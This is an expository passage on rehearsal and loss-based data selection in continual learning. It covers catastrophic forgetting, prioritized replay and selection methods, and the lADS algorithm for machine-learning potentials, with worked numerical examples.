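# Rehearsal and Loss-Based Data Selection in Continual Learning

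## Why a network forgets and what rehearsal does about it

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, means training one model on data that keep arriving, without starting over each time. When a neural network trains on new data, its error on earlier data often rises steeply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The most direct remedy is rehearsal, or replay, in which the model trains again on some old examples while it learns the new ones.

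Rehearsal uses computing time, because every old example in a training step takes a place that a new one could have had. Adaptive data selection is meant to make good use of that time by picking, at each step, the old and new examples most worth training on. These are usually the ones on which the model's last recorded error was large, plus some others to guard against forgetting. Researchers have built such methods for image, detection and language models. An unusually detailed one, lifelong adaptive data selection (lADS), comes from chemistry. Eckhoff and Reiher (2023) introduced it in *Lifelong Machine Learning Potentials* for networks that predict the energies of molecules.

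### Loss, gradient steps and subsamples

A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training compares the network's output for an example with the correct output, the target, and measures the difference as a single number, the loss, which is often the squared error. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

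Computing the gradient over a large data set takes too much computation, so each step uses a small sample of examples, the training subsample (often called a mini-batch). Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) describe the average effect of these steps in *Rehearsal revealed*. If example i enters the subsample with selection probability p_i, the expected step follows the sum, over all examples, of p_i times the gradient of that example's loss. Equal probabilities give the desired gradient, that of the average loss on the full data set. In continual learning without rehearsal, p_i is zero for every old example, so the old gradients drop out of the sum and nothing in the step opposes a change that ruins the old answers.

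### Forgetting in a model with two weights

The effect already appears in a model small enough to work by hand. Let the output be y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, with both weights starting at zero. Example A has input (1, 1) and target 1. Example B has input (1, 0) and target 0. Each step trains on one example and is just long enough to bring that example's error to zero, which gives the rule

new w = old w + (target − output) · x / (x1² + x2²).

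The table follows the weights and the size of the error on each example as training alternates between A and B.

| Step | Weights (w1, w2) | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Train on A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Train on B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Train on A | (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Train on B | (0, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Train on A | (0.125, 0.875) | 0 | 0.125 |
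| Train on B | (0, 0.875) | 0.125 | 0 |

If training stops using A after the third row, the weights stay at (0, 0.5) no matter how many more times B is used, and the error on A stays at 0.5. If training keeps using A as well as B, the remaining error halves each round, and the weights approach (0, 1), which fits both examples exactly.

The network forgets A even though it has enough capacity to fit both A and B. Any weights with w1 + w2 = 1 fit A, and one such pair, (0, 1), also fits B. But the step on A goes to the nearest fitting point, (0.5, 0.5), where w1 supplies half the answer. Fitting B then requires w1 to be zero, and because A is absent from that step, w2 does not rise to compensate.

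Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed linear models of this sort in general. For single examples, their update is the rule above, long known as the Kaczmarz method for solving linear equations one at a time. When two tasks alternate, their bound on the distance to the joint solution shrinks by a factor of cos²θ per round, where θ is the angle between the tasks. The inputs of A and B are 45 degrees apart and cos² 45° is one half, which explains the halving in the table.

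That angle also causes the most forgetting in a single pass. In Evron and colleagues' analysis, forgetting after one visit to each task depends on cos²θ·(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the inputs. This is zero for parallel or perpendicular inputs and peaks at 45 degrees. Replacing B with the input (1, −1) would have left the output for A unchanged. Over many rounds, however, forgetting lasts longest for nearly parallel tasks because each correction is so small.

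The order in which the model sees the tasks matters more than the angle between them. If the model sees each task only once, Evron and colleagues can construct sequences that make it forget almost everything it learned earlier. If the tasks recur, in a cycle or at random, forgetting falls toward zero. This is the simplest mathematical case for rehearsal, though it rests on the strong assumption that a single set of weights fits all the tasks perfectly.

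### How researchers measure forgetting

The usual measure compares the loss on an old task at two moments. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, state it as follows for T tasks in sequence, where L_i is the loss on task i and w_i the weights just after training on it:

F = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [ L_i(w_T) − L_i(w_i) ], summed over i = 1 to T − 1.

In the two-weight example, the squared error on A rose from 0 just after training on A to 0.25 after training on B, so F = 0.25. Evron and colleagues use a simpler quantity, the average loss on all tasks seen so far, which is 0.125 for the same weights. Forgetting scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define forgetting the same way.

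A deeper weakness of the subtraction is that it averages gains on old tasks together with losses. Training on new data sometimes improves a model on old data, an effect known as backward transfer, so a model that gets worse on one old task and better on another by the same amount scores zero. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Forgetting is Everywhere* and add that decades of study have produced no unified definition of forgetting. They propose treating it as a break in the consistency of a model's predictions from one update to the next, regardless of its test score. For selection methods, the older measure remains the practical one, since users mostly care whether errors on old data have increased.

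A low forgetting score is also easy to get. If we freeze the two-weight model after it learns A, it forgets nothing, but its error on B stays at 0.5. Researchers judge a continual learner on both stability, the ability to keep old learning, and plasticity, the ability to take in new learning.

### From the first experiments to modern rehearsal

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 addition problems that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the problems that involve a two. After a single pass through the twos, the network no longer answered the ones correctly. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990 in networks modelling human recognition memory, and adding more units did not help. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed rehearsal as a remedy, along with pseudo-rehearsal, in which the network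 trains on substitutes for old data that are no longer available.

Pseudo-rehearsal still works. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model with two million weights learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition of three-digit inputs, one task after another. A replay loss added to the training objective penalised changes in the model's predictions on text that the model itself had generated. This eliminated forgetting without storing any examples. However, the tasks were tiny, and a model can only rehearse this way if it can generate plausible versions of its old data.

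Verwimp and colleagues studied the loss landscape, the loss viewed as a surface over all possible weights, to explain why a few stored examples can protect what a model learned from thousands. They split three image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Mini-Imagenet) into sequences of tasks, kept 50 or 100 examples per task, and built each mini-batch from ten new and ten stored examples. Compared with training on new data alone, rehearsal raised average accuracy by 60% on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on Mini-Imagenet, so the benefit was much smaller on the two harder collections.

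They then moved in a straight line from the weights after the first task to the weights after later ones, measuring the first task's loss along the way. The loss rose gradually, with no peak in between. Rehearsal had kept the model inside the low-loss region it reached on the first task, or at least on the edge of that region.

When a new task begins, the stored examples have almost no loss and the new ones have a lot, so the new data dominate the gradient and pull the weights away until the two losses balance. The model ends up near the edge of the region where the stored examples have low loss. This is a problem because a small set of stored examples approximates that edge poorly. In Verwimp and colleagues' Mini-Imagenet runs, the model overfitted the stored examples. Their loss was zero, while the loss on the first task's test images had risen clearly.

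As a check, they trained for a few steps on stored examples alone after each new task, to push the weights back inward. Accuracy on MNIST rose from 72.9% to 82.3% with 100 stored examples, but only from 90.2% to 91.8% with 1,000, as one would expect if overfitting is worst for small stores. The gain on CIFAR-10 was within the noise.

Deng and colleagues studied when rehearsal should happen. In linear models, they compared training on old and new data together, which remains the common practice, with learning the new task first and then revisiting the old tasks one by one. Revisiting afterwards led to less forgetting when the tasks were dissimilar. For deep networks, they combined the two methods, mixing in similar tasks and revisiting dissimilar ones later, and this worked better than mixing alone.

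A network can forget an early task even if it replays all old data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, a theoretical study from 2026, proves this for a simplified data model. The forgetting can happen when the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. Training on tasks with a strong signal first can help prevent it.

### Scarce storage or scarce computing time

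Most research on rehearsal assumes that storage is the main constraint. The learner may keep only a small memory buffer of old examples, and common image benchmarks allow 20 per class, or about 4% of the training data. How well rehearsal works then depends heavily on which examples the learner stores and how it samples them during training.

Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forget Forgetting* that the assumption of scarce storage does not match practice. By their figures, storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month, while renting a machine with eight A100 GPUs costs over $30 an hour. Many projects keep all their old data on disk but have limited time to train on them again.

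On an image benchmark of ten successive tasks, Cho and colleagues found that storing more old data reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy on new tasks. If a model keeps everything and samples it uniformly, the tenth of ten equal-sized tasks makes up only a tenth of each subsample on average, so the model learns the new task less well. A learner with a full archive therefore still has to choose what to train on. lADS is designed for this setting, where the old data are available and the algorithm decides which of them to use computing time on.

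### Machine-learning potentials

Eckhoff and Reiher built lADS for machine-learning potentials, which predict a molecule's energy from the position and chemical element of every atom. The slope of that energy with respect to each atom's position gives the force on the atom. The training targets come from quantum-chemical calculations, usually density functional theory, which are accurate but slow. A trained potential approximates them with far less computation. Chemists report energy errors in millielectronvolts per atom (meV/atom) and force errors in millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å), normally as a root mean square over many structures. A common goal is "chemical accuracy", an error of one kilocalorie per mole for the whole molecule. This is about 3.6 meV/atom for the molecules of up to 12 atoms that Eckhoff and Reiher (2025) studied in *Lifelong and Universal Machine Learning Potentials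 for Chemical Reaction Network Explorations*. They set the goal for forces at 100 meV/Å.

A potential is reliable only near the structures it has trained on. Eckhoff and Reiher give the example of one trained on water, which will fail for separate hydrogen and oxygen gas. Simulations keep reaching new structures that require new calculations, and the conventional response is to retrain from scratch on all the data. If data come in 16 equal batches and each retraining covers all batches so far, the total is 136 batches' worth of training, compared with 16 for a single pass over the stream. Training on only the newest batch would take less compute but would cause catastrophic forgetting.

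### What selection has to solve

Choosing a subset of the old data for rehearsal raises three problems, and the two-weight model shows each of them.

Forgetting is the one already worked through: leave A out, and its error returns.

Redundancy wastes training steps on examples that other examples already cover. If we add an example with input (2, 0) and target 0, every step on B fits it too, so training on it right after B changes nothing. A long chemical simulation produces many such near-copies.

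Wrong data can stop a network from fitting correct data. If a third example with input (0, 1) and target 0 is added to A and B, no weights fit all three, because B and the third example force both weights to zero and A needs them to sum to one. Training on A, then B, then the third example takes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and back to (0, 0), so every round ends with an error of 1 on A. Evron and colleagues' guarantee does not apply here because it assumes that a joint solution exists. More rehearsal does not help, and one of the examples has to be removed. In a continuous stream there is little chance to clean the data beforehand, as Eckhoff and Reiher point out, so the training procedure itself must identify the wrong example.

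The loss is relevant to all three, so most selection methods start from it, but it is an ambiguous signal. In this last case, the error after each round is entirely on A, and A may well be the correct example.

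## Turning an example's loss into its chance of being selected

The simplest way to act on losses is to make each example's selection probability proportional to its last-known loss, the loss it had when the model last trained on it:

p_i = L_i / (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_N)

Here N is the number of examples. An example with twice the loss of another enters the training subsample twice as often. Recording the losses adds almost no computation, because each training step already computes the losses of its own examples.

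### What skipping low-loss examples saves

In a training step, the forward pass runs an example through the network to get its output and loss, and the backward pass then works back through the layers to get the gradient. Jiang, Wong and colleagues report in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019) that the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass on ordinary hardware. So about two thirds of the step's time goes to computing the gradient, which is usually close to zero for an example the model already fits.

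If a model's output is y and the target is t, the squared-error loss is (y − t)², and its gradient is 2(y − t) times the gradient of y. An example with a loss of 0.01 has an error of 0.1, and one with a loss of 1 has an error of 1. The second example's gradient is therefore ten times as large if y is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases. It may not be, so the loss is only a proxy for the size of the gradient.

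Loss seems to be a good basis for selecting examples. Jiang and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and compared the gradient of a whole batch with the gradient of the tenth of the batch with the highest losses. The two gradients had the same sign for more than 80% of the weights. After the first pass over the data, the gradient of the high-loss examples also matched the batch gradient better than the gradient of a random subset did.

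There is also a theoretical argument for sampling by loss. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017), in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, start from the known result that a training step makes the most expected progress when its gradient varies least from draw to draw. This happens when each example's chance of being selected is proportional to its gradient norm (the length of its gradient). But in their test on MNIST's handwritten digits, sampling by gradient norm took over 100 times as long as sampling by loss. They proved that the loss gives a tighter upper bound on the gradient norm than uniform sampling assumes, and in practice sampling by loss reduced the variation about as well as sampling by gradient norm.

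### What the rule optimises

Changing the selection probabilities also changes what the model learns. Putting the rule into the expected step, the sum of p_i times the gradient of L_i (written ∇L_i), gives

Σ p_i ∇L_i = Σ L_i ∇L_i / Σ L_j = ½ ∇(Σ L_i²) / Σ L_j,

because the gradient of L² is 2L∇L. The denominator changes the length of the step but not its direction. Training therefore minimises the sum of the squared losses, where ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses. (This holds exactly only if the recorded losses are up to date.)

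To get the original objective back, we multiply the gradient of each drawn example by 1/(N·p_i). The probabilities then cancel:

Σ p_i · 1/(N·p_i) · ∇L_i = (1/N) Σ ∇L_i.

Importance sampling draws high-loss examples more often but gives each draw a smaller weight in the update, so the average step is the same as under uniform sampling and the steps vary less around it.

Katharopoulos and Fleuret generalised the weight to 1/(N·p_i^k), which makes training minimise the sum of L_i^(2−k). Setting k = 1 gives the original objective, and k = 0 gives the sum of squared losses. As k becomes more negative, the largest loss in the data set increasingly dominates the sum. They kept k below 1 because they expected extra weight on rare, hard examples to help the model on new data.

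How much the power matters depends on whether the targets are right. Suppose the data contain the same input four times, with targets 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the last target is a mistake. The network has to give the same output for all four copies.

| What training minimises | Best output |
|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.25 |
| Cubed error | 0.37 |
| Fourth power of the error | 0.41 |
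| Largest error | 0.5 |

Sampling examples in proportion to their squared error, without correcting for the sampling, is equivalent to minimizing the fourth power of the error. If three examples with the same input share the correct label and a fourth is mislabeled, ordinary squared error pulls the output a quarter of the way toward the wrong label. The sampling rule raises that to 41%.

### When one example takes most of the draws

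Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.7, and each is selected with probability proportional to its loss. The losses sum to 3, so the last example gets 90% of the draws and the others about 3% each. If the last example is correct but hard, this is a sensible use of computing time, since the model has little left to learn from the other three. If its label is wrong, about 90% of the backward passes train the model on an error.

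The correction weights only partly help. They are 0.28 for the last example and 7.5 for each of the others, so each example again counts for a quarter of the objective. But the weights don't change the selection probabilities, so a wrong example still takes 90% of the computing time.

The large weights are also a risk. If the loss of one of the three easy examples has risen since the model last trained on it, its gradient is no longer small, but the weight still multiplies it by 7.5 the next time the example is drawn. Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2007 that this "could give the network a shock". Loshchilov and Hutter (2015) cite the warning in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* and leave the weights out. When they tried adding them, held-out accuracy was worse in every case.

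A milder remedy is to add a constant to every loss before computing the probabilities. Katharopoulos and Fleuret suggest a constant of at most half the average loss. Here that maximum is 0.375, and adding it cuts the last example's selection probability from 90% to 68%.

### Prioritized experience replay

The best-known scheme for moving between uniform and error-driven sampling comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. The agent stores its experiences as transitions, each containing a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation, and trains on them repeatedly. The counterpart of the loss is the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the value the network predicted and the sum of the reward and the value it predicts for the next situation.

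Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, gave each transition a priority q_i equal to the size of its last-known error plus a small constant, so that no probability falls to zero. Two exponents then set the sampling and the correction:

P(i) = q_i^α / Σ q_j^α  and  w_i = (1/(N·P(i)))^β.

With α = 0 the sampling is uniform, and with β = 1 the weights fully correct for non-uniform sampling. They also divide all the weights by the largest one, so that a weight can only shrink a step. They used α = 0.6, which would give the last of our four examples 71% of the draws if its loss were its priority. They raised β from 0.4 to 1 during training, reasoning that some bias does little harm early on, when the agent's data and targets are still changing, and matters most near the end.

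*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) shows that if the loss is the error to the power τ, prioritized replay has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling with a loss equal to the error to the power τ + α − αβ. With squared error, this power starts at 2.36 and ends at 2 under Schaul and colleagues' settings. Sampling in proportion to a squared-error loss amounts to α = 2 and β = 0, which gives the fourth power in the table.

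Prioritized replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised the standard agent's median score from 48% to 106% of human level. It also raised a stronger agent's median over 57 games from 111% to 128%, and matched that agent's original performance with roughly half the training. Prioritized replay needed a step size a quarter as large because high-error transitions give larger gradients.

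Some of this benefit may come from the changed objective, which we could also get by sampling uniformly and changing the loss. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by comparing a corrected sampler with a uniformly sampled loss that has the same expected gradient. On simulated robot control, the two performed equally well, so the sampling itself added nothing there. On ten Atari games, the sampler was clearly better. It beat ordinary prioritized replay on nine, while the changed loss did worse than prioritized replay on six. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that choosing what to replay matters more when rewards are rare or distant.

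Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, explain why error-driven sampling tends to help early in training. Sampling examples in proportion to their error while minimising squared error is equivalent to minimising cubed error, which has a steeper slope when errors are large. They proved that, for 1,000 examples that all start with an error of 2, minimising cubed error brings the average error down to 0.57 sooner than minimising squared error. When errors are small, cubed error has the flatter slope, so the advantage fades.

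In a small supervised test, Schaul and colleagues also removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and left the test set balanced. Sampling by last-known error, with no correction and no information about the imbalance, did nearly as well as training that gave the rare digits 100 times the weight. Errors on the rare digits fell more slowly, so the sampler kept selecting those images.

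### Losses go out of date

An example's last-known loss was computed with the network's weights from some earlier step. Each later step changes the weights, but the recorded loss changes only when the sampler next draws the example.

A recorded loss that is too low lasts because the sampler rarely draws the example, whereas one that is too high is corrected when the sampler soon draws the example again. Schaul and colleagues point out that a transition with a low error on its first visit may effectively never be replayed. Selection makes the problem worse. When Jiang and colleagues tracked five CIFAR-10 images, the images' selection probabilities fluctuated more under selective training than under ordinary training.

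Pan and colleagues tested how outdated errors affect prioritized sampling. They trained a small network to fit a noisy curve that oscillates eight times as fast on one half as on the other. One version recomputed every example's error after each step, and another updated only the errors of the examples it had just used, as prioritized replay does. The second version could perform significantly worse, both on this task and on a simple reinforcement learning task. Even with up-to-date errors, prioritized sampling had much less advantage over uniform sampling when the training set had only 400 examples, because the sampler can only choose among the examples it has.

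A forward pass over the whole data set takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so keeping every loss up to date after each step is impractical. The early methods differ mostly in how they deal with this problem.

### Online batch selection

Loshchilov and Hutter rank all examples by last-known loss, from highest to lowest, and make the selection probability fall exponentially with rank. A parameter s sets the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. With s = 100 on MNIST's 50,000 training images, the top tenth of the ranking gets about 37% of the draws.

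Ranking limits the damage any one example can do. With s = 100, the top example is selected only about 4.7 times as often as under uniform sampling, whether its loss is two or a thousand times the average. However, ranking ignores how much harder one example is than another.

With s = 100, training on MNIST was much faster than usual. With s = 10^8 it was faster still for ten epochs, but then the loss stopped falling and training sometimes diverged. Recomputing all the losses every second epoch largely fixed this. It added about 20% overhead and gave a fivefold speedup over the whole run. When the settings of both the new and the ordinary method were tuned, the speedup was threefold.

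The gains did not carry over to CIFAR-10. In preliminary runs, batch selection was slightly better than drawing images at random but no better than the usual practice of shuffling the data and going through it once per epoch. Shuffling is a stronger baseline than independent random draws because it uses every example in each epoch.

### Selective-Backprop

Selective-Backprop, a method by Jiang and colleagues, avoids stale losses by running a forward pass on every example in each epoch. It then randomly selects examples for the backward pass. An example's chance of being selected is its percentile among recent losses, raised to a power β. With β = 2, an example at the 50th percentile has a 25% chance, one at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance, and about a third of all examples are selected.

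If a forward pass takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, ordinary training takes three units per example. When a third of the examples are selected, checking takes one unit per example and training adds an average of one more, because the implementation repeats the forward pass on the selected examples. The total is two units, a third less than ordinary training, and half of it is spent on checking.

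The speedup depended on how redundant the data was. On SVHN, a set of about 600,000 images of house numbers, the method came close to ordinary training's final error 3.4 to 3.5 times as fast. It was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and about 1.2 times as fast on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. Ordinary training reached lower final errors when given plenty of time, and stronger selection widened the gap. At 25% selection on CIFAR-100, the method's final error was 2.54 percentage points higher.

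Jiang and colleagues also randomly changed some of the labels in CIFAR-10. With 1% or 10% of the labels wrong, the final accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary training. With 20% wrong, the network overfitted the wrong labels and its final error rose.

They then reintroduced some staleness by computing the selection losses only every third epoch and reusing them in between. This reached the target error rates 26% faster on average, with little loss of final accuracy. More elaborate substitutes, including a moving average of past losses and a statistical model that predicted the next one, did no better. Losses a few epochs old are therefore good enough on an ordinary, fixed image collection. This fits Loshchilov and Hutter's remark that their method depends on the ranking of the losses changing slowly.

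Recent work is still trying to reduce the computation needed to check examples. Many selection methods need a full forward pass on every example, but *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025) stops the pass early for the examples it drops. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), on choosing training data for language models, recomputes only some of its stored gradient-based scores. Recomputing 30% of the scores was enough to select the top 10% of examples, and recomputing more added little.

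### LeDAS and the direction of the loss

Of the many later methods, some compare the loss with that of a second model trained on held-out data to estimate how much of it is reducible, and others track a moving average of the loss. *OrderDP* (2026) is one of a group of methods that aim for the speed of selection without the bias, and it cites the result that reweighting can restore the original objective.

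Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample Hardness*, question the loss itself as a measure of what an example has left to teach. Two images may both have a loss of 1, where one has come down from 2 and the other has gone up from 0.5. A rule based on the size of the loss treats them alike. Their method, LeDAS, keeps a moving average of each example's loss and another of its change from round to round, and it computes three scores:

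- hardness, the averaged loss;
- progress, the averaged change with its sign reversed, which is high when the loss is falling;
- deterioration, the averaged change when the loss is rising, and zero otherwise.

LeDAS rescales the scores to a common range and adds them with weights that vary during training. A small second network sets the weights and receives a reward based on how much the loss on the full data set then falls. LeDAS multiplies the sum by a bonus that grows with the time since the model last trained on the example, up to a fixed limit. It then selects the examples with the highest scores, without random sampling.

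Deterioration is the score closest to a measure of forgetting, since the loss on an old example rises as the model forgets it. The bonus gives limited protection because it multiplies the score, so an example that scores zero stays at zero however long it goes unselected. Schaul and colleagues had suggested an additive bonus that grows without limit, which would guarantee that every example is eventually selected again.

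On ImageNet-1K, a standard set of over a million photographs, an image network that trained on 60% of the data per round reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 76.4% when it trained on all of it. GPU time fell from 140 hours to 84.9. InfoBatch, an earlier loss-based method, reached 76.5% in 84 hours, so the newer scores improved little on it in this test.

The time saving is also uncertain. Gan and colleagues say that LeDAS evaluates the loss on the full data set after each round. If a forward pass takes a third as long as training on the same data, one pass per epoch would add nearly six hours to a run that takes 17.5 hours on all the data. They report a selection overhead of 0.114 hours, which is hard to reconcile with that design unless the evaluations are much less frequent or their time is counted elsewhere.

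In their tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, selecting half the data per round gave 42.8% accuracy without any of the three scores, 48.0% with hardness alone, and 49.1% with all three. Most of the gain therefore came from hardness, the size of the loss. The direction of change in the loss added about one percentage point at this setting, 0.1 when the method selected 30% of the data, and 0.7 when it selected 70%. Removing the bonus for long-neglected examples lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

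Gan and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on half the data per round, with the same number of training steps as for the full set. The results matched or slightly exceeded those from using all the data. Some of the gains are tiny, such as a rise from 82.5% to 85% on AMC 2023, which is one more correct answer on a 40-problem mathematics test.

### What changes when the data keep arriving

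The image and language experiments all used fixed data sets, where every example is available from the start and the model can revisit it many times. Reinforcement learning is closer to a stream, because the agent keeps producing new transitions. Schaul and colleagues' agent kept only the latest million transitions, but the older ones came from earlier, worse versions of its behaviour. Losing them therefore mattered less than losing old data would for a chemist, who still wants the old molecules predicted correctly after adding a new family.

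New examples in a stream have no last-known loss, so methods usually select them first. Loshchilov and Hutter set every loss to infinity at the start, and Schaul and colleagues store new transitions at the highest priority so that each is selected at least once. Eckhoff and Reiher's lADS similarly treats an untrained example at first like the worst-fitted example on record. For poorly fitted examples, lADS makes the selection probability proportional to the last-known loss times a selection factor that reflects the example's history.

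When examples are sampled in proportion to their recorded loss, a new batch can take most of the draws. Suppose a model has 900 old examples with a loss of 0.01 each and receives 100 new ones with a loss of 1 each. The old examples are 90% of the data but have only 9 of the 109 units of loss, so they get about 8% of the draws, or fewer than three places on average in a subsample of 32. A new example is drawn about once every three or four steps, and an old one about once every 340. Meanwhile, training on the new data may raise the true losses of the old examples, but their recorded losses stay at 0.01.

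Correction weights do not solve this. Each old example drawn would have a weight of about 11, at a time when its gradient may have grown. The weights would also restore the plain average over all 1,000 examples, only a tenth of which are new. Cho and colleagues found that this kind of dilution hurts new learning.

Refreshing the losses takes more compute as the archive grows. In the earlier example of 16 equal batches, recomputing every loss once after each arrival takes forward passes on 136 batches. A forward pass takes a third of the compute of training, so this equals training on about 45 batches, nearly three times as much as a single training pass over the stream. Eckhoff and Reiher use the losses that training already produces and accept that many will be out of date. To keep old examples from dropping out of training, they reserve part of each subsample for examples that the model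 already fits well.

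## Dividing each training step between new, poorly fitted and well fitted examples

lADS fills each training subsample in two draws. The loss draw favours examples with a high last-known loss, along with examples the model has never trained on. The rehearsal draw then picks from the remaining examples and favours those with a low loss. The rehearsal share is the fraction of the subsample that the rehearsal draw fills. Verwimp and colleagues kept this fraction fixed at one half, but lADS adjusts it after every step, depending on whether the loss has just risen or fallen.

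### The 2023 draw, line by line

Eckhoff and Reiher call each training step an epoch, although it uses only part of the data. For every example i, lADS stores the last-known loss L_i and a selection factor S_i. The factor starts at 1, falls while the model keeps fitting the example well, and rises while the model keeps failing to fit it. The draw works as follows, where M is the largest last-known loss on record.

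1. Take the subsample size that the user has chosen. If fewer examples than that are still in use, reduce it to their number. Excluded examples have a selection factor of zero.
2. Multiply the size by the rehearsal share and round down. This gives the number of places for the rehearsal draw, and the loss draw gets the rest.
3. Give each example the weight S_i · L_i / M for the loss draw. An example that the model has never trained on has no loss, so its weight is the largest selection factor of any example.
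4. Divide the weights by their sum to get probabilities, and draw the poorly fitted part.
5. Give each example not yet drawn the weight S_i · (1 − L_i / M) for the rehearsal draw. Examples with the loss M and examples never trained on get a millionth of the smallest non-zero weight.
6. Divide by the sum again, draw the well fitted part, and train on both parts together. The new losses then overwrite the old ones.

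In the loss draw, lADS divides by M to put untrained examples on the same scale as old ones. The division cancels out when lADS compares two old examples.

lADS never sorts the examples into a fitted and an unfitted group. Both draws cover the whole pool with graded weights, so an example with a middling loss can enter through either one. The selection factor multiplies the weight in both draws. An example whose factor has fallen to 0.2 therefore becomes about five times rarer in each, and the rehearsal share does not shield it. lADS needs this, because it has to find out whether the model still fits the example after training on it only rarely.

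To resume training later, a user has to save the last-known loss, selection factor and count of recent very large errors for each example still in use. The user also has to save the latest mean loss and the rehearsal share.

In the 2023 experiments, Eckhoff and Reiher subsampled a tenth of the training data for the two smaller data sets, or about 774 of 7,740 molecular structures for the larger of the two. For a third, bigger set, they lowered the fraction to 4.07%, which kept the number of structures per step the same.

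### One step worked by hand

Suppose the pool has five old examples with last-known losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5, and one new example. All selection factors are 1, the subsample has three places, and the rehearsal share is 0.4. Since 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds down to 1, the rehearsal draw gets one place and the loss draw gets the other two.

The largest loss is 1.5, so each old example's weight in the loss draw is its loss divided by 1.5. The new example has a weight of 1, and the weights add up to 3. If the loss draw picks the new example and the one with loss 1.5, the rehearsal draw chooses among the other four, whose rehearsal weights also add up to 3.

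| Last-known loss | Weight in loss draw | Probability | Weight in rehearsal draw | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.933 | 0.311 |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.044 | 0.867 | 0.289 |
| 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.089 | 0.733 | 0.244 |
| 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.178 | 0.467 | 0.156 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.333 | already drawn | |
| none (new) | 1 | 0.333 | already drawn | |

The probabilities in the third column apply to the first of the two places. lADS uses an example at most once per step, so the remaining examples' probabilities rise for the second place. The loss draw picks exactly this pair one time in three, and the new example gets one of the two places 63% of the time.

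If the new example isn't picked, it can't be used until the next step. Suppose the loss draw picks the examples with losses 0.8 and 1.5. The new example then has about a three in ten million chance of being picked in the rehearsal draw, because of the millionth in line 5.

### When the two draws add up to uniform sampling

The loss draw tends to pick high-loss examples and the rehearsal draw low-loss ones, so their biases should cancel at some rehearsal share. To find that share, we assume N old examples with selection factors of 1 and mean loss m, and ignore the rule that each example enters at most once per step.

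The losses sum to N·m, so the loss draw picks example i with probability L_i / (N·m). The rehearsal weights 1 − L_i/M sum to N·(1 − m/M), so the rehearsal draw picks it with probability (M − L_i) / (N·(M − m)). With a rehearsal share g, the chance that a given place goes to example i is

p_i = (1 − g) · L_i / (N·m) + g · (M − L_i) / (N·(M − m)).

This is a straight line in L_i, with slope

(1/N) · [ (1 − g)/m − g/(M − m) ].

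The slope is zero when (1 − g)(M − m) = g·m, which gives

g = 1 − m/M.

At this share, every example is sampled with probability 1/N. A smaller share makes high-loss examples more likely to be sampled, and a larger share makes low-loss examples more likely. An example whose loss equals the mean has probability 1/N at any share.

The five old losses have a mean of 0.6 and a maximum of 1.5, so the balance point is 1 − 0.6/1.5 = 0.6. The table gives the probability for each old example at four shares.

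| Last-known loss | Share 0 | Share 0.4 | Share 0.6 | Share 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.144 | 0.2 | 0.219 |
| 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.156 | 0.2 | 0.215 |
| 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.178 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.222 | 0.2 | 0.193 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.167 |

Eckhoff and Reiher cap the share at 2/3. In this small example, the cap is above the balance point, so at the cap the model would train most often on the examples it already fits best. That can only happen if 1 − m/M is below 2/3, meaning the largest loss is less than three times the mean. If the largest loss is higher than that, sampling favors examples with high losses at every share lADS can reach. In a pool of thousands of examples, the largest loss will nearly always be more than three times the mean. The 2023 algorithm treats a loss as suspicious only when it is more than 56 times the average.

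A large M also changes what the rehearsal draw does. If the largest loss is 20 times the mean, a perfectly fitted example has a rehearsal weight of 1 and an example with the mean loss has a weight of 0.95. The rehearsal draw is then close to uniform sampling over everything except the very worst examples. The combined probability is roughly

p_i ≈ (1/N) · [ (1 − g)·L_i/m + g ],

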